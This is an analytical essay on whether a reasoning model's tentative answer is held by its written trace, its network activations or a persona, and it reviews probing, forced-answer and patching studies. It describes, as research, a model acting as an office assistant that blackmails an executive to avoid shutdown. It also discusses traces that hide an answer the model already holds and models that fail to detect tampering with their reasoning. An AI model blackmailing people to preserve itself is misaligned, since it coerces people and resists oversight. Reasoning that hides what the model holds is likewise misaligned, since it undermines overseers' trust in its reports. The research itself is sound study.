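*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) defends a more cautious view called embedded cognition. On this view, people depend heavily on notebooks and other props, but these are tools that the mind uses, not parts of it. Suppose someone with a telephone can easily ring directory assistance, does so whenever they need a number, and trusts the operator. The first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions would imply that this person has many beliefs about strangers' phone numbers. Requiring that the person endorsed the information in the past avoids this result, but the endorsing happens inside the person. This gives the inner thinker a special status, and Rupert thinks it is simpler to say that this thinker uses a tool.

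Traces raise the same difficulty. If a user pastes in a friend's working, including "so the answer is 100", the network can use that line as easily as one it wrote itself, and only past endorsement distinguishes the two.

Rupert also argues that memory and notebooks behave too differently for one science to cover both. In one type of experiment, people learn a list of married couples and are then told that everyone has divorced and remarried. They learn the new couples more slowly than the old ones, because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes both lists down can just read from the second one. People also remember a pair such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence linking the two words, and a notebook shouldn't show that effect either.

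Some defenders of the extended mind reply that its outer parts needn't resemble the inner ones, and may be useful because they are different. Traces are also less like notebooks than Rupert's argument would suggest. The old list is still available to the network when it starts the new one, so at the end of the price trace it has to handle both 100 and 96. The wrong titles planted in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* sometimes became the model's answer, even with the documents still in view. This is closer to interference in memory than to somebody reading the right page of a notebook, though it isn't the same as the experiment with couples.

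Rupert can call the notebook a tool only if its user would exist without it. Otto would, with his habits, his wishes and some memories. Without any text, though, the running instance is just weights with nothing to process, so it is much less obvious who is using the trace. Rupert also appeals to conservatism, which favours the familiar boundary between a person's body and the world, but a running instance has no familiar boundary. Adams and Aizawa's objection holds up better. A muscle that couldn't contract at all without its nerve still wouldn't contain the nerve, and the instance's total dependence on the trace may likewise just be very strong coupling.

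Clark and Chalmers mention the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's suggestion that even the memory inside a person's head is like an outside resource that the real inner processes search. They suspect that this would make the mind too small for most people's taste. Similarly, if a running instance's text is outside it, and so is everything the network can rebuild from that text, then the thinker is only a single forward pass.

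### State over Tokens

Levy and colleagues more or less accept that picture. They think the forgetful person at the whiteboard would write down intermediate results, do several calculations mentally before writing a single word, and perhaps use private abbreviations. Someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

Under Levy and colleagues' rule, each new state is the old text plus one computed token. Because the token is drawn at random, they treat the random seed, the number that determines the draw, as part of the input. People use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, but Levy and colleagues argue that the tokens are the only thing that persists between a language model's steps.

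If the text is a state, we also should not expect it to show how the calculation was done. Unlike a log, a state only needs to contain what the next step requires, and different calculations can lead to the same state. The program for the Catalan numbers could work out two numbers per step and write down only the second, leaving 1, 5 and 42 with no sign of the numbers in between. Similarly, "so the answer is 100" records the result the price calculation had reached so far, but not the steps that led to it.

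At every step, the state is the entire text so far, which after the correction includes both 100 and 96. Like the cache, the text gives one current answer only when the network computes it. State over Tokens therefore supports the coupled system as the holder more strongly than the text alone, since the rule produces nothing without the network.

### What the cached activations add

One objection to the whiteboard analogy is that the network keeps a key-value cache as well as the written text. Levy and colleagues answer that the cache only saves time, because the network could recompute everything in it from the tokens. This is also why a trace can be moved to another server, provided the new server has the same weights.

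Those who favour the text can therefore treat the cache as dispensable, however large it is. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has only a slow, narrow connection to the rest of her mind. They say she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street, provided she can retrieve the address without much trouble. By the same reasoning, the text could serve as memory even though it contains only a few words and the cache contains millions of numbers.

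Those who favour the network can reply that later passes use the cache while it exists, and that Beckmann and Butlin changed a model's replies by editing the cache alone. Levy and colleagues' statement that internal states don't carry over is therefore correct about the mathematical function but misleading about the machine. In a more accurate version of the whiteboard story, the person would also have a private notebook with detailed thoughts about each word on the board. They would use the notebook while they had it, and could write the same notes again from the board if somebody stole it.

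Another problem with the argument that the cache adds no information is that it applies to the trace as well. If the service always picked the most probable token instead of drawing at random, the question and the weights would determine the whole trace, so "so the answer is 100" would add no information to the question. Yet the network might still need that text to get any further. With random draws, a token that had probability $p$ adds $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is about 0.5 bits for "100" at 70% and 1.7 bits for "Wait" at 30%. The question, the earlier text and the weights already implied everything else in those two tokens.

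Something can hold an answer even if the answer could be recomputed. A person who could work out a friend's age from her date of birth may still remember the age. Something holds a tentative answer if it keeps the answer in a form that the next steps can use without redoing the work, and both the cache and the written word can do this. The written word also has the advantage of entering the next pass at the first layer. Levy and colleagues cite theoretical results that writing out tokens increases what a model can compute, at least in specific constructions, so the text is more than a copy of something the network had already finished.

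Part of the disagreement about what persists is about what the word means. Only the text has to be kept when a trace moves to another server. But the price trace normally stays on one server, where the text and the cache both last longer than the few tokens during which 100 is the tentative answer.

### Whether "100" has to mean 100

Even if the trace helps to hold an answer, that answer might differ from the one a reader sees. Levy and colleagues imagine a second Catalan program that writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52 instead of 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. At each step it subtracts 10 from the numbers it reads, does the usual calculation and adds 10 to the result. At the end it subtracts 10 and reports 42. It works just as well as the ordinary program, but anyone who took its intermediate numbers literally would misread every one.

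In principle, a network could write the price in code. If it wrote its working answers 4 too high, "100" would stand for 96 and there would have been no mistake. The rest of the trace makes that unlikely, because the correction gives a reason why 100 is wrong. A reward for correct final answers doesn't rule out a code, but Levy and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining on ordinary language may incline models to use words with their usual meanings, since an elaborate code would go against the patterns they learned.

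Some experiments show that a trace can be useful without being meaningful. In 2024, as Quanta Magazine recounts, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. One of them, William Merrill, says there is no guarantee that a chain of thought is meaningful. But this result also counts against the idea that the text holds the tentative answer. Rows of dots of the same length are identical, so if a model's tentative answer partway along were 100 rather than 96, the difference would have to be in its activations.

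In 2025, Kambhampati's research group replaced the correct traces in a model's training data with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found that the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Levy and colleagues cite this as a case in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered accurately. The group also found that a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid one before a correct solution. Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling, which can help someone remember something even if the words barely matter. If the comparison holds for the price trace, writing "so the answer is 100" could have helped the network reach 96 even if 100 was never its answer.

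The planted titles are evidence that words in a trace can also function with something close to their English meaning. If "the answer is" followed by a title were a code for something unrelated, we would not expect the model to reply with that title. But the models gave the planted title as the reply in fewer than half of the cases, and they all belonged to one family.

It is less clear how this applies to the strongest models. The researchers who spoke to Quanta accepted that failures on some reasoning tasks, especially in smaller open models, may not occur in the newest products. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. Outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models.

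## Reading off the answer partway through: text, activations and forced answers

The words "so the answer is 100" are one sign of a model's answer at that point in the trace. Researchers can also look for the answer in the activations, cut the trace short and make the model answer immediately, or copy activations into another run and see what answer results. These methods can give different answers for the same point in a trace, partly because they suit different possible holders of the answer (the network, the persona or the written trace).

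### Four ways to take a reading

The simplest method is to have a person or a second language model read the trace up to some point and judge which answer it has reached. This suits questions about the trace, which consists only of text, and about the persona, whose thoughts we infer mainly from that text. It can't detect an answer that the network has but hasn't written.

Probing uses the model's activations instead. Partway through a trace, a probe like the ones that read the Othello board might assign 80% probability to the answer 96 and 15% to the answer 100. This method suits the view that the running instance holds the tentative answer. These probabilities depend on what the researchers trained the probe to predict, usually the answer the model eventually gives.

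To force an answer, a researcher stops the trace, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and writes the start of a reply, such as "The answer is", which the model then has to complete. The model's output depends on the whole trace up to that point, so the method fits the view that the network and the text hold the tentative answer together. The reply also comes in the Assistant's voice, so someone who thinks the persona holds the answer could treat it as the character answering a sudden question.

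Patching means copying activations from one run into another, replacing those the network would have computed. If the second run then gives the right answer when it otherwise wouldn't, the copied activations probably contributed. This method assumes that an answer, or something leading to it, can still affect the output without the text that originally surrounded it.

### Reasoning Theater

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared text reading, probing and forced answers in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

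Their text reader was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told it to infer which option the reasoning model would end up choosing, not to answer the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the trace gave no clear sign.

The probes worked only when they combined activations from many tokens. A probe that used a single token's activations predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux 31.9% of the time, when chance was about 28%. A probe that pooled activations from all the tokens so far was right 88.0% of the time. The pooling probe learns how heavily to weight each token, much as an attention head does, and predicts the answer from the weighted combination. The same kind of probe trained on random answers did no better than chance, which suggests that the one trained on R1's answers was reading information already in the activations.

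If the running instance has an answer partway through, the answer may be spread over the key-value cache, since it is probably not encoded in every token's activations. The network would then have to combine the pieces, as the probe does. Attention heads can do that, but the probe's success doesn't show that they do. Pooling also mixes old activations with new ones, so after the correction in the price trace, a pooling probe would still have access to activations from when the network favoured 100.

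On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, long before the text reader could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its final answer but keeps generating text that doesn't reveal it. They measured this as the difference between the rates (slopes) at which the probe and the text reader improved over the trace. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two datasets differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

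These numbers measure differences in how fast accuracy improves, not gaps in accuracy itself. Suppose the text reader improves from 30% to 95% over a trace while the probe improves from 85% to 95%. If the trace has length 1, the slopes are 0.65 and 0.10, and they differ by 0.55. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead throughout would score 0, so R1's 0.012 on the harder questions doesn't mean that the probe and the text reader agreed. The probe was somewhat ahead there too.

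One MMLU-Redux question asked about the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in B, the answer for Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38 the difference between the versions came up in the text, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The Python example resembles the price trace, but includes a probe reading for the abandoned answer.

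"Performative" may be too strong a word for the first case. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer can sensibly go through the alternatives before committing to it, without putting on an act. The trace did leave out the probe's confidence, but nothing in the model's training specifically rewarded reporting it. On the same questions, smaller versions of R1 also showed less of a gap between probe and text. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A strong model might have 96 available as soon as it has processed the price question, while a weak one might have to work it out in the text.

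Boppana and colleagues also looked at inflection points, where a trace shows backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 R1 traces, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below that. These traces had 2.0 inflection points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. This is a weaker pattern than the researchers describe in their abstract, where they write that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading.

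The timing is even less clear. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's reading as in other ten-step stretches. That didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the inflection points seemed to come before the shifts. The pattern also changed with the window length and the threshold for counting a shift. Inflection points are more common in traces where the probe's confidence is lower, but a "Wait" doesn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's reading.

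### The trajectory of forced answers

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, followed the forced answer through individual traces. They cut each trace after every sentence and forced an answer, which gave them an answer trajectory

$$T = (A_0, A_1, \ldots, A_n)$$

where $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning and $A_i$ is the answer after $i$ sentences. The last-switch index is

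$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

and they set it to −1 if the answer never changes.

Many changes were brief. A transient flip is a departure from an answer that lasts at most three sentences before the earlier answer returns. The model Qwen3-4B had about two per trace on multiple-choice questions and more than three on numerical ones. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as noise and remove them with a smoothing rule, which accepts a new answer only after it has lasted for $k$ sentences in a row:

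$$\tilde{A}_i = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } A_i = A_{i-1} = \cdots = A_{i-k+1} \\ \tilde{A}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They report that for Qwen3-4B the predicted answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote about 760 tokens after the last change. Both figures fit the smoothed trajectories. In the raw trajectories, the answer changed in about 37% to 43% of queries, depending on whether the four task types are weighted by size, and the model wrote roughly 510 to 550 tokens after the last change.

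The average also combines tasks with very different rates. After smoothing, the answer changed in about 1% of queries when the model only had to choose a tool, in 33% of multiple-choice questions, and in 76% of numerical ones. The price question is numerical, so on this evidence its forced answer would probably change at least once.

Smoothing can also delete the kind of answer at issue here. Suppose the forced answers in a longer version of the price trace were 96, 96, 96, 100, 96, 96, 96. The raw trajectory has two switches. With $k = 3$, the smoothed one has none, because 100 lasted for only one sentence. That is reasonable for finding out when a model could safely stop, but not for finding out whether anything held 100 for a moment, because applying the rule means assuming that nothing did.

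The point at which the answer is settled also depends on the definition. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to leave out redundant reasoning, marks the first point at which a forced answer is correct. In the invented trajectory, that point comes before any reasoning, but the last raw switch comes after the fourth sentence.

Text after the last switch may include checks that could have changed the answer, although the phrase "decide early and explain later" suggests that it is all explanation. The last switch is also known only once the trace is over. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested how secure a correct answer is before that point. They found 379 points at which a model with 1.5 billion weights gave a correct forced answer, and sampled four new continuations from each. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the answer. On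 average, continuing lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, and a few problems accounted for most of that loss. So correct answers are usually fairly secure once a forced answer shows them. This finding doesn't extend to wrong answers such as 100, which continuing is meant to replace.

### Predicting an answer is not the same as finding one

Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict the model's final answer. Such a probe could succeed even if the model doesn't have an answer yet. Similarly, a teacher who knows a pupil well might be 95% sure that the pupil will get a sum right before the pupil has read it.

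Zhou and colleagues distinguish a model's commitment from its verdict. The commitment is the probability that its answer would be correct if it had to stop now, and the verdict is the probability that its answer will be correct if it continues reasoning. Two traces can have the same verdict of 50% but commitments of 75% and 25%. A perfect probe for the final outcome would give the same reading for both traces.

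They also prove that an accurate verdict has no predictable trend. If $\Phi_t$ is the verdict at step $t$, then

$$\Phi_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi_{t+1} \mid \text{everything up to step } t\right]$$

which means that today's forecast already equals the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. In the price trace, just after "so the answer is 100", the model closes its working with a probability of 60% and writes "Wait" with a probability of 30%. Suppose that closing always leads to 100, that "Wait" leads to 96 nine times in ten, and that the remaining tokens lead to 96 three times in ten. The chance of ending with 96 is then

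$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.30$$

If the random draw picks "Wait", the chance jumps to 90%. An ideal probe for the final answer would therefore switch from 100 to 96 at "Wait", before the trace has given any reason against 100. This could explain part of the link between inflection points and shifts in the probe, without any change in what the network currently accepts. The explanation fits GPT-OSS better than R1 on MMLU-Redux, because the inflection points seemed to come before the shifts in GPT-OSS and after them in R1.

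The Python question is some evidence that the probes also pick up an answer the model is about to abandon, since the probe gave B a high probability before the model rejected it. But a well-calibrated forecast of 90% should be wrong one time in ten, and we can't tell from one trace whether this was one of those times.

A probe can also detect which word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had models solve puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes at the token just before a trace first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear, and the other predicted the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%. The final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, against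 a baseline of 18.6%. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

The probe had difficulty finding the final answer until the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, it had fallen back to 39%.

This matters for the price trace because the network gave "100" a 70% probability at "is", the token just before it. A probe there would almost certainly find 100, but it couldn't show whether the activations represented 100 as the price or only as the likely next token.

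Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern when they tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned on, using multiple-choice general-knowledge questions and a pooling probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. Probe accuracy was 63 percentage points above its baseline for the final answer, compared with 23 points for the next option. The probe beat its baseline by 40 points even before the trace had mentioned any option, so it wasn't just detecting an imminent word. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it wasn't solving the questions either. The model, task and probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, and Han and colleagues could not establish which difference reversed the result.

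An exploratory test on the puzzles replaced the activations just before one candidate with activations from just before another. The next candidate mentioned changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when nothing was replaced. Changing what a model is about to write can therefore leave its final answer unchanged, at least when the trace is only considering a candidate. The activations at "is" in "So the answer is 100" may affect the final answer more, because that sentence does more than mention a candidate in passing.

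### What a forced answer adds

Forced answers seem closer to a tentative answer, because they concern what the model would answer now. But forcing adds a marker and the opening of a reply, and each added token brings another forward pass in which the network can calculate something. If a model that had only written "The price rises by 20%" gave 96 when forced, it might have worked out 96 only after being stopped, just as a person who hasn't thought about a question can produce an answer when somebody demands one.

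The forced answer can also repeat a claim the trace has just made. At 90 of their points, Zhou and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model had made an error and giving a wrong number as the correct answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards repeated the wrong number in 64.4% of cases and were correct in 32.2%. When they let the model continue instead, it ended with the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, almost the same rate as without the added sentence, and with the wrong number in 5.0%.

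The experiment can't distinguish between two plausible explanations for this result. The model may have accepted the wrong number for a while and then found the mistake, in which case the forced answer correctly revealed a tentative answer that a prediction of the final answer would miss. Or it may have copied the most recent statement because it had no chance to check it. The experiment does show that if a model is forced to answer just after the words "so the answer is 100" and gives 100, that would be weak evidence that the network had favoured 100 independently of them.

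*Reasoning Theater* reports a similar sign. In versions of R1 with 14 and 32 billion weights, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probe did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model, interrupted partway through a calculation, relied too heavily on it and gave a plausible answer instead of the one it was going to reach. In the full-sized R1, by contrast, forced answers did well from the start on the easier questions.

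Forcing can be informative if researchers record the whole spread of answers and not just the most likely one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about future events. On 67% of the questions, the model's forced answer, given without any reasoning, matched the answer it most often reached after reasoning. For about two-thirds of the questions, reasoning concentrated probability on the leading candidate. Such a model may have no single tentative answer, only several candidates with different probabilities. Reasoning would then narrow them down without one answer replacing another at any particular moment.

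### Activations moved into another run

Patching has produced the most striking claims about hidden answers. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, solve 1,319 arithmetic word problems twice, once reasoning step by step and once giving only the answer. They then copied a single token's activations from one layer of the reasoning run into the same layer of the answer-only run, at the last token of the prompt, and let the answer-only run continue as usual.

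Without patching, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems when it reasoned and 8.7% when it gave only an answer. At least one patch led the answer-only run to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 that the model had got wrong when it reasoned.

"At least one" makes this sound more impressive than it is. Llama's reasoning on these problems averaged 179 tokens, and the researchers patched about half of its 32 layers, which makes about 2,900 patches per problem. If each patch had only a 0.2% chance of producing the right number by luck, and the patches were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

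$$1 - 0.998^{2900} \approx 0.997$$

To check whether the contents of the patches mattered, the researchers replaced the successful ones with random numbers of the same overall size. Of these, 20.7% still gave the right answer, so most of the successes, but not all, depended on the activations.

A good patch also seems to give the second run a useful start on the problem, which that run then solves, rather than a finished answer. Patches that led the model to write out full working produced a correct answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the model simply gave a number. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than those from the last quarter, and activations at verbs worked far more often than those at the numbers being added or multiplied. If the patches carried a stored answer, one would expect late tokens and numbers to work best.

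On this reading, a failed trace contains states from which the network could have reached the right answer, but it doesn't usually contain that answer as a rejected or unspoken opinion. If patching activations from the price trace into another run produced 96, that wouldn't show that anything had held 96 while the trace read 100.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the activations that had led to the right answer when patched, subtracted half the average of those that hadn't, and turned the answer-only run's state to point in that direction. This raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for step-by-step reasoning, and Llama wrote only about 19 tokens per question. It also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had missed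 both with and without reasoning.

However, the researchers had to know the correct answer to sort the activations, so some of the success may come from that knowledge. When they averaged the directions for a whole task, accuracy went back to 46%, and a first attempt to predict a question's direction from its prompt gave no improvement either. A useful control would be to sort the activations by whether they led to a particular wrong answer. If the resulting direction made the model give that wrong answer just as reliably, the method would show what researchers can make the model write, not what the model had already worked out.

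### Is the reasoning latent?

A network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use, and use is one of the criteria for a belief-like state. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million weights on an arithmetic task that requires searching and backtracking. Using probes, they could predict from its activations whether its reasoning was on the right track. But none of the directions they found consistently improved the reasoning when they altered the activations along it. So even if a model's activations contain information that its current path is wrong, the model might write "Wait" for some other reason.

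The network sometimes seems to use what a probe finds. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered activations along the direction for that decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The trace often contained reasons for the changed decision rather than arguments against it. However, choosing whether to call a tool is simpler than doing a calculation, and a network can have a bias towards an action before it has worked anything out.

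In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) uses evidence of this kind to compare three hypotheses about what mainly carries a model's reasoning: a series of internal states, the visible text, or the extra computation that writing more tokens allows. Wang favours internal states as the default working hypothesis, but doesn't consider a successful probe enough evidence and asks for experiments that change the internal states, the text and the amount of computation separately.

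Wang's own results depended on the task. Methods that worked on internal states did best on ordinary arithmetic problems, by 1.9 percentage points. Methods based on visible text did best by 2.3 points where a written plan was required to find the answer, and extra computation did best by 3.4 points on mathematics that needed a lot of search. On the arithmetic problems, the model did 4.9 points better when Wang kept the relevant internal state and corrupted the text than when he kept the text and removed the state. Where the written plan was required, the model did better with the text kept and the state removed.

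The price question is ordinary arithmetic, so this is some support for looking in the running instance. But "latent" describes what carries out the reasoning and leaves open whose answer it is. An internal state could carry the reasoning and still represent what a character thinks, as the shifting truth readings reported by Lampinen and colleagues suggest. The hypotheses also overlap in practice, because later internal states depend on the words already in the trace.

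### Three invented readings of the price trace

Suppose researchers stop the price trace just after "so the answer is 100" and apply three of the methods. These readings are invented:

| Method | Reading |
|---|---|
| Text so far | 100 |
| Probe trained on final answers | 96 at 75%, 100 at 20%, others at 5% |
| 100 forced answers | 100 in 48, 96 in 46, other numbers in 6 |

The probe's reading is consistent with the network representing the price as 96 while the character said 100, but it doesn't prove this. The same explanation could account for the split in the forced answers, if the network's own estimate makes 96 more likely and the words in the trace make 100 more likely.

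But the readings would also fit a network whose best answer so far was 100. Suppose the model writes "Wait" 80% of the time, more often than in the earlier calculation, and "Wait" leads to 96 nine times in ten. Those cases alone give 96 a 72% chance. The probe could then be detecting that the model is likely to check its answer and that its checks usually succeed, even if no state yet represents 96 as the price. The 46 forced answers of 96 might come from a quick calculation that the network does only when it has to reply.

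Researchers could try to separate these explanations by preventing the model from writing "Wait" or any similar word, forcing it to reply immediately. If it still replied 96, despite having just written 100, that would suggest 96 was already available to the network. A reply of 100 would be harder to interpret, because the network might represent 96 but still answer 100 to keep the character consistent. Researchers could also add a few meaningless tokens before the forced answer. If 96 became more common as the network got more forward passes, at least some of those answers would be newly calculated. And if altering the activations behind the probe's reading didn't change how often the model corrected itself, the network probably wasn't using them for the correction.

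Until someone ran such tests, the conclusion would differ between the candidates. The trace contains 100, and the character has asserted 100. The running instance might favour 96 or might only be likely to reach it. The coupled system, which a forced answer measures most directly, would have no settled answer.

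## Editing, handing over and removing the trace

A probe or a forced answer leaves the trace unchanged, so all three accounts can explain the result. Editing the trace is a harder test. Suppose a researcher stops the price trace after "so the answer is 100", changes the 100 to 90, and lets the model continue. If the written line holds the tentative answer, that answer is now 90, and the model should go on from it, as Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. If the running instance holds the answer, the model should tend to ignore the 90 and either return to 100 or move on to 96. If a persona holds it, the model's reaction should depend on whether 90 is a believable slip for that character.

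The test does not cleanly separate the text from the network's state. Researchers normally edit the text and then run the network over the new version, which replaces the cached activations at the edited word and everything after it. At "is", just before the edit, the network still gives "100" a probability of 70%, so the running instance now contains both a written 90 and an earlier state that favours 100.

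### Changing a step

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and altered their wording to see whether the final answer changed. If it stays the same, the written reasoning probably wasn't what produced it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, applied this idea to single steps. They changed the numbers in a step by small random amounts, forced an answer, and measured how much less (or more) probable the model's original final answer had become. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step $s$ is

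$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

where $y^*$ is the answer the model gives after its full trace, $C$ is the earlier steps, and a prime marks an altered version. The first difference shows whether the model needs the step, and the second shows whether the step can lead to the answer when the rest of the trace is unreliable. If altering a step lowers the probability of 96 from 0.90 to 0.88 in an intact trace, and from 0.40 to 0.10 in an altered one, the score is 0.16.

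This study is the source of Quanta Magazine's report that many steps have minimal causal impact, meaning here a score of 0.005 or less. Such steps were generally less common in larger models. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its traces. Some of the steps with minimal impact were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers that came before a check. The check in the trace still had the right result, but the model did not use it and gave a wrong answer.

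A line can therefore state an answer without helping to preserve it. This counts against the view that the text alone holds the answer, though a low score can also come from repetition. Traces often propose the same answer several times, so altering one copy may matter little while the others remain. The second half of the score is meant to catch such cases, but there a page of altered numbers may outweigh the one correct copy.

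Zhao and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separates steps the model uses from steps it doesn't. Moving a step's activations along this direction, without changing its words, could make a model use a step it would otherwise have ignored, including checks that corrected an earlier error. The difference was therefore in the activations. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) reports a related pilot test that replaced the activations at the trace's tokens with activations from a run without reasoning. The answers often depended only weakly on these activations, especially for question answering, but some stretches of the trace mattered in arithmetic and logic.

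A step's effect also depends on its position. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step at a time, cut everything after it, and measured how much the right answer's lead over the nearest alternative shrank. The effect was largest 70% to 85% of the way through the trace and then dropped. On school arithmetic, however, it peaked at step 5 of 6, so only one step shows the decline. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps have more effect on average, which mostly agrees with this result if influence rises for most of the trace and falls at the very end. Ye and colleagues' models were also small and not trained as reasoning models.

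Gemma 2 9B got 99% of a set of logic problems right, yet its preference for the right answer grew by about half when its reasoning was corrupted. The written steps can hardly have been holding the answer. Editing only cases like this would support the view that the network holds the answer, while editing only the arithmetic cases would support the view that the trace does.

### Sentences the model would have written

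Researchers who edit a trace usually write the new words themselves or take them from somewhere else. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) suspected that this makes traces look less influential than they are. They used a scenario in which a model acting as an office assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some traces lead to blackmail. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause, and counted how often the model still blackmailed the executive.

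The inserted sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's traces in other contexts, and all had effects close to zero on the final decision. For comparison, Macar and colleagues had the model generate many next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail altogether. Bogdan and colleagues had already used resampling in *Thought Anchors* (2025) to identify which sentences in a trace influence its outcome.

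The immediate effects were much more alike. In the blackmail scenario, the text just after the insertion changed plan in 64.7% of cases with handwritten sentences and 67.4% with resampled ones. So the model often followed a handwritten sentence for a line or two and then returned to its original plan. This is roughly what the network account predicts, though the text had some initial influence.

The network computes the same activations for identical sentences in the same place in the same text, whoever wrote them, so it can't have distinguished its own sentences by their origin. The resampled sentences must have worked better because of their content, perhaps because it fitted the situation more closely. Having been written by the same weights in another context didn't help. The relevant fact seems to be whether this network would have been likely to write the sentence at that point in the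 text.

### Who wrote this line?

Clark and Chalmers's past-endorsement condition makes a practical difference only if something in the system registers where a line came from. If the trace holds whatever is written in it, inserted and original lines should have the same effect. If the network holds the answer, their effects could differ, because the activations before a line record what the network was about to write. If the persona holds it, the persona should disown lines that are out of character, whether they were inserted or original.

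The best evidence for such a record comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. He gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called it an accident. In other trials, he added the activation pattern for the filled-in word while the network was processing the original sentence. The model then accepted the word as intentional more often, and made up a reason for thinking of it. Adding the pattern after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect.

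The visible words were the same with and without the added pattern, so the model's claim to have meant the word depended partly on earlier activations. This is evidence that the running instance keeps something like a record of its intentions, but the evidence comes from single words rather than steps in a calculation. Lindsey also notes that the most effective layer differed from the one in his other introspection tests, which suggests that several mechanisms are involved.

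This kind of check would give odd results on the price trace. An inserted "100" would pass as the model's own, since the network was about to write "100" anyway. A "96" that the model did write, by sampling an option with a 10% chance, might look like an accident. The check compares a line with what the network would probably have written, but past endorsement depends on what actually happened. Someone who can alter the activations can also plant an endorsement, just as someone might give Otto a false memory of writing an entry.

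Models are much worse at noticing changes to longer reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, warned four open reasoning models that someone might have altered their traces, then altered half of the traces. The models usually detected changes only slightly better than chance. On two of the three question sets, this was mostly true even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. Without a warning, the models performed at chance.

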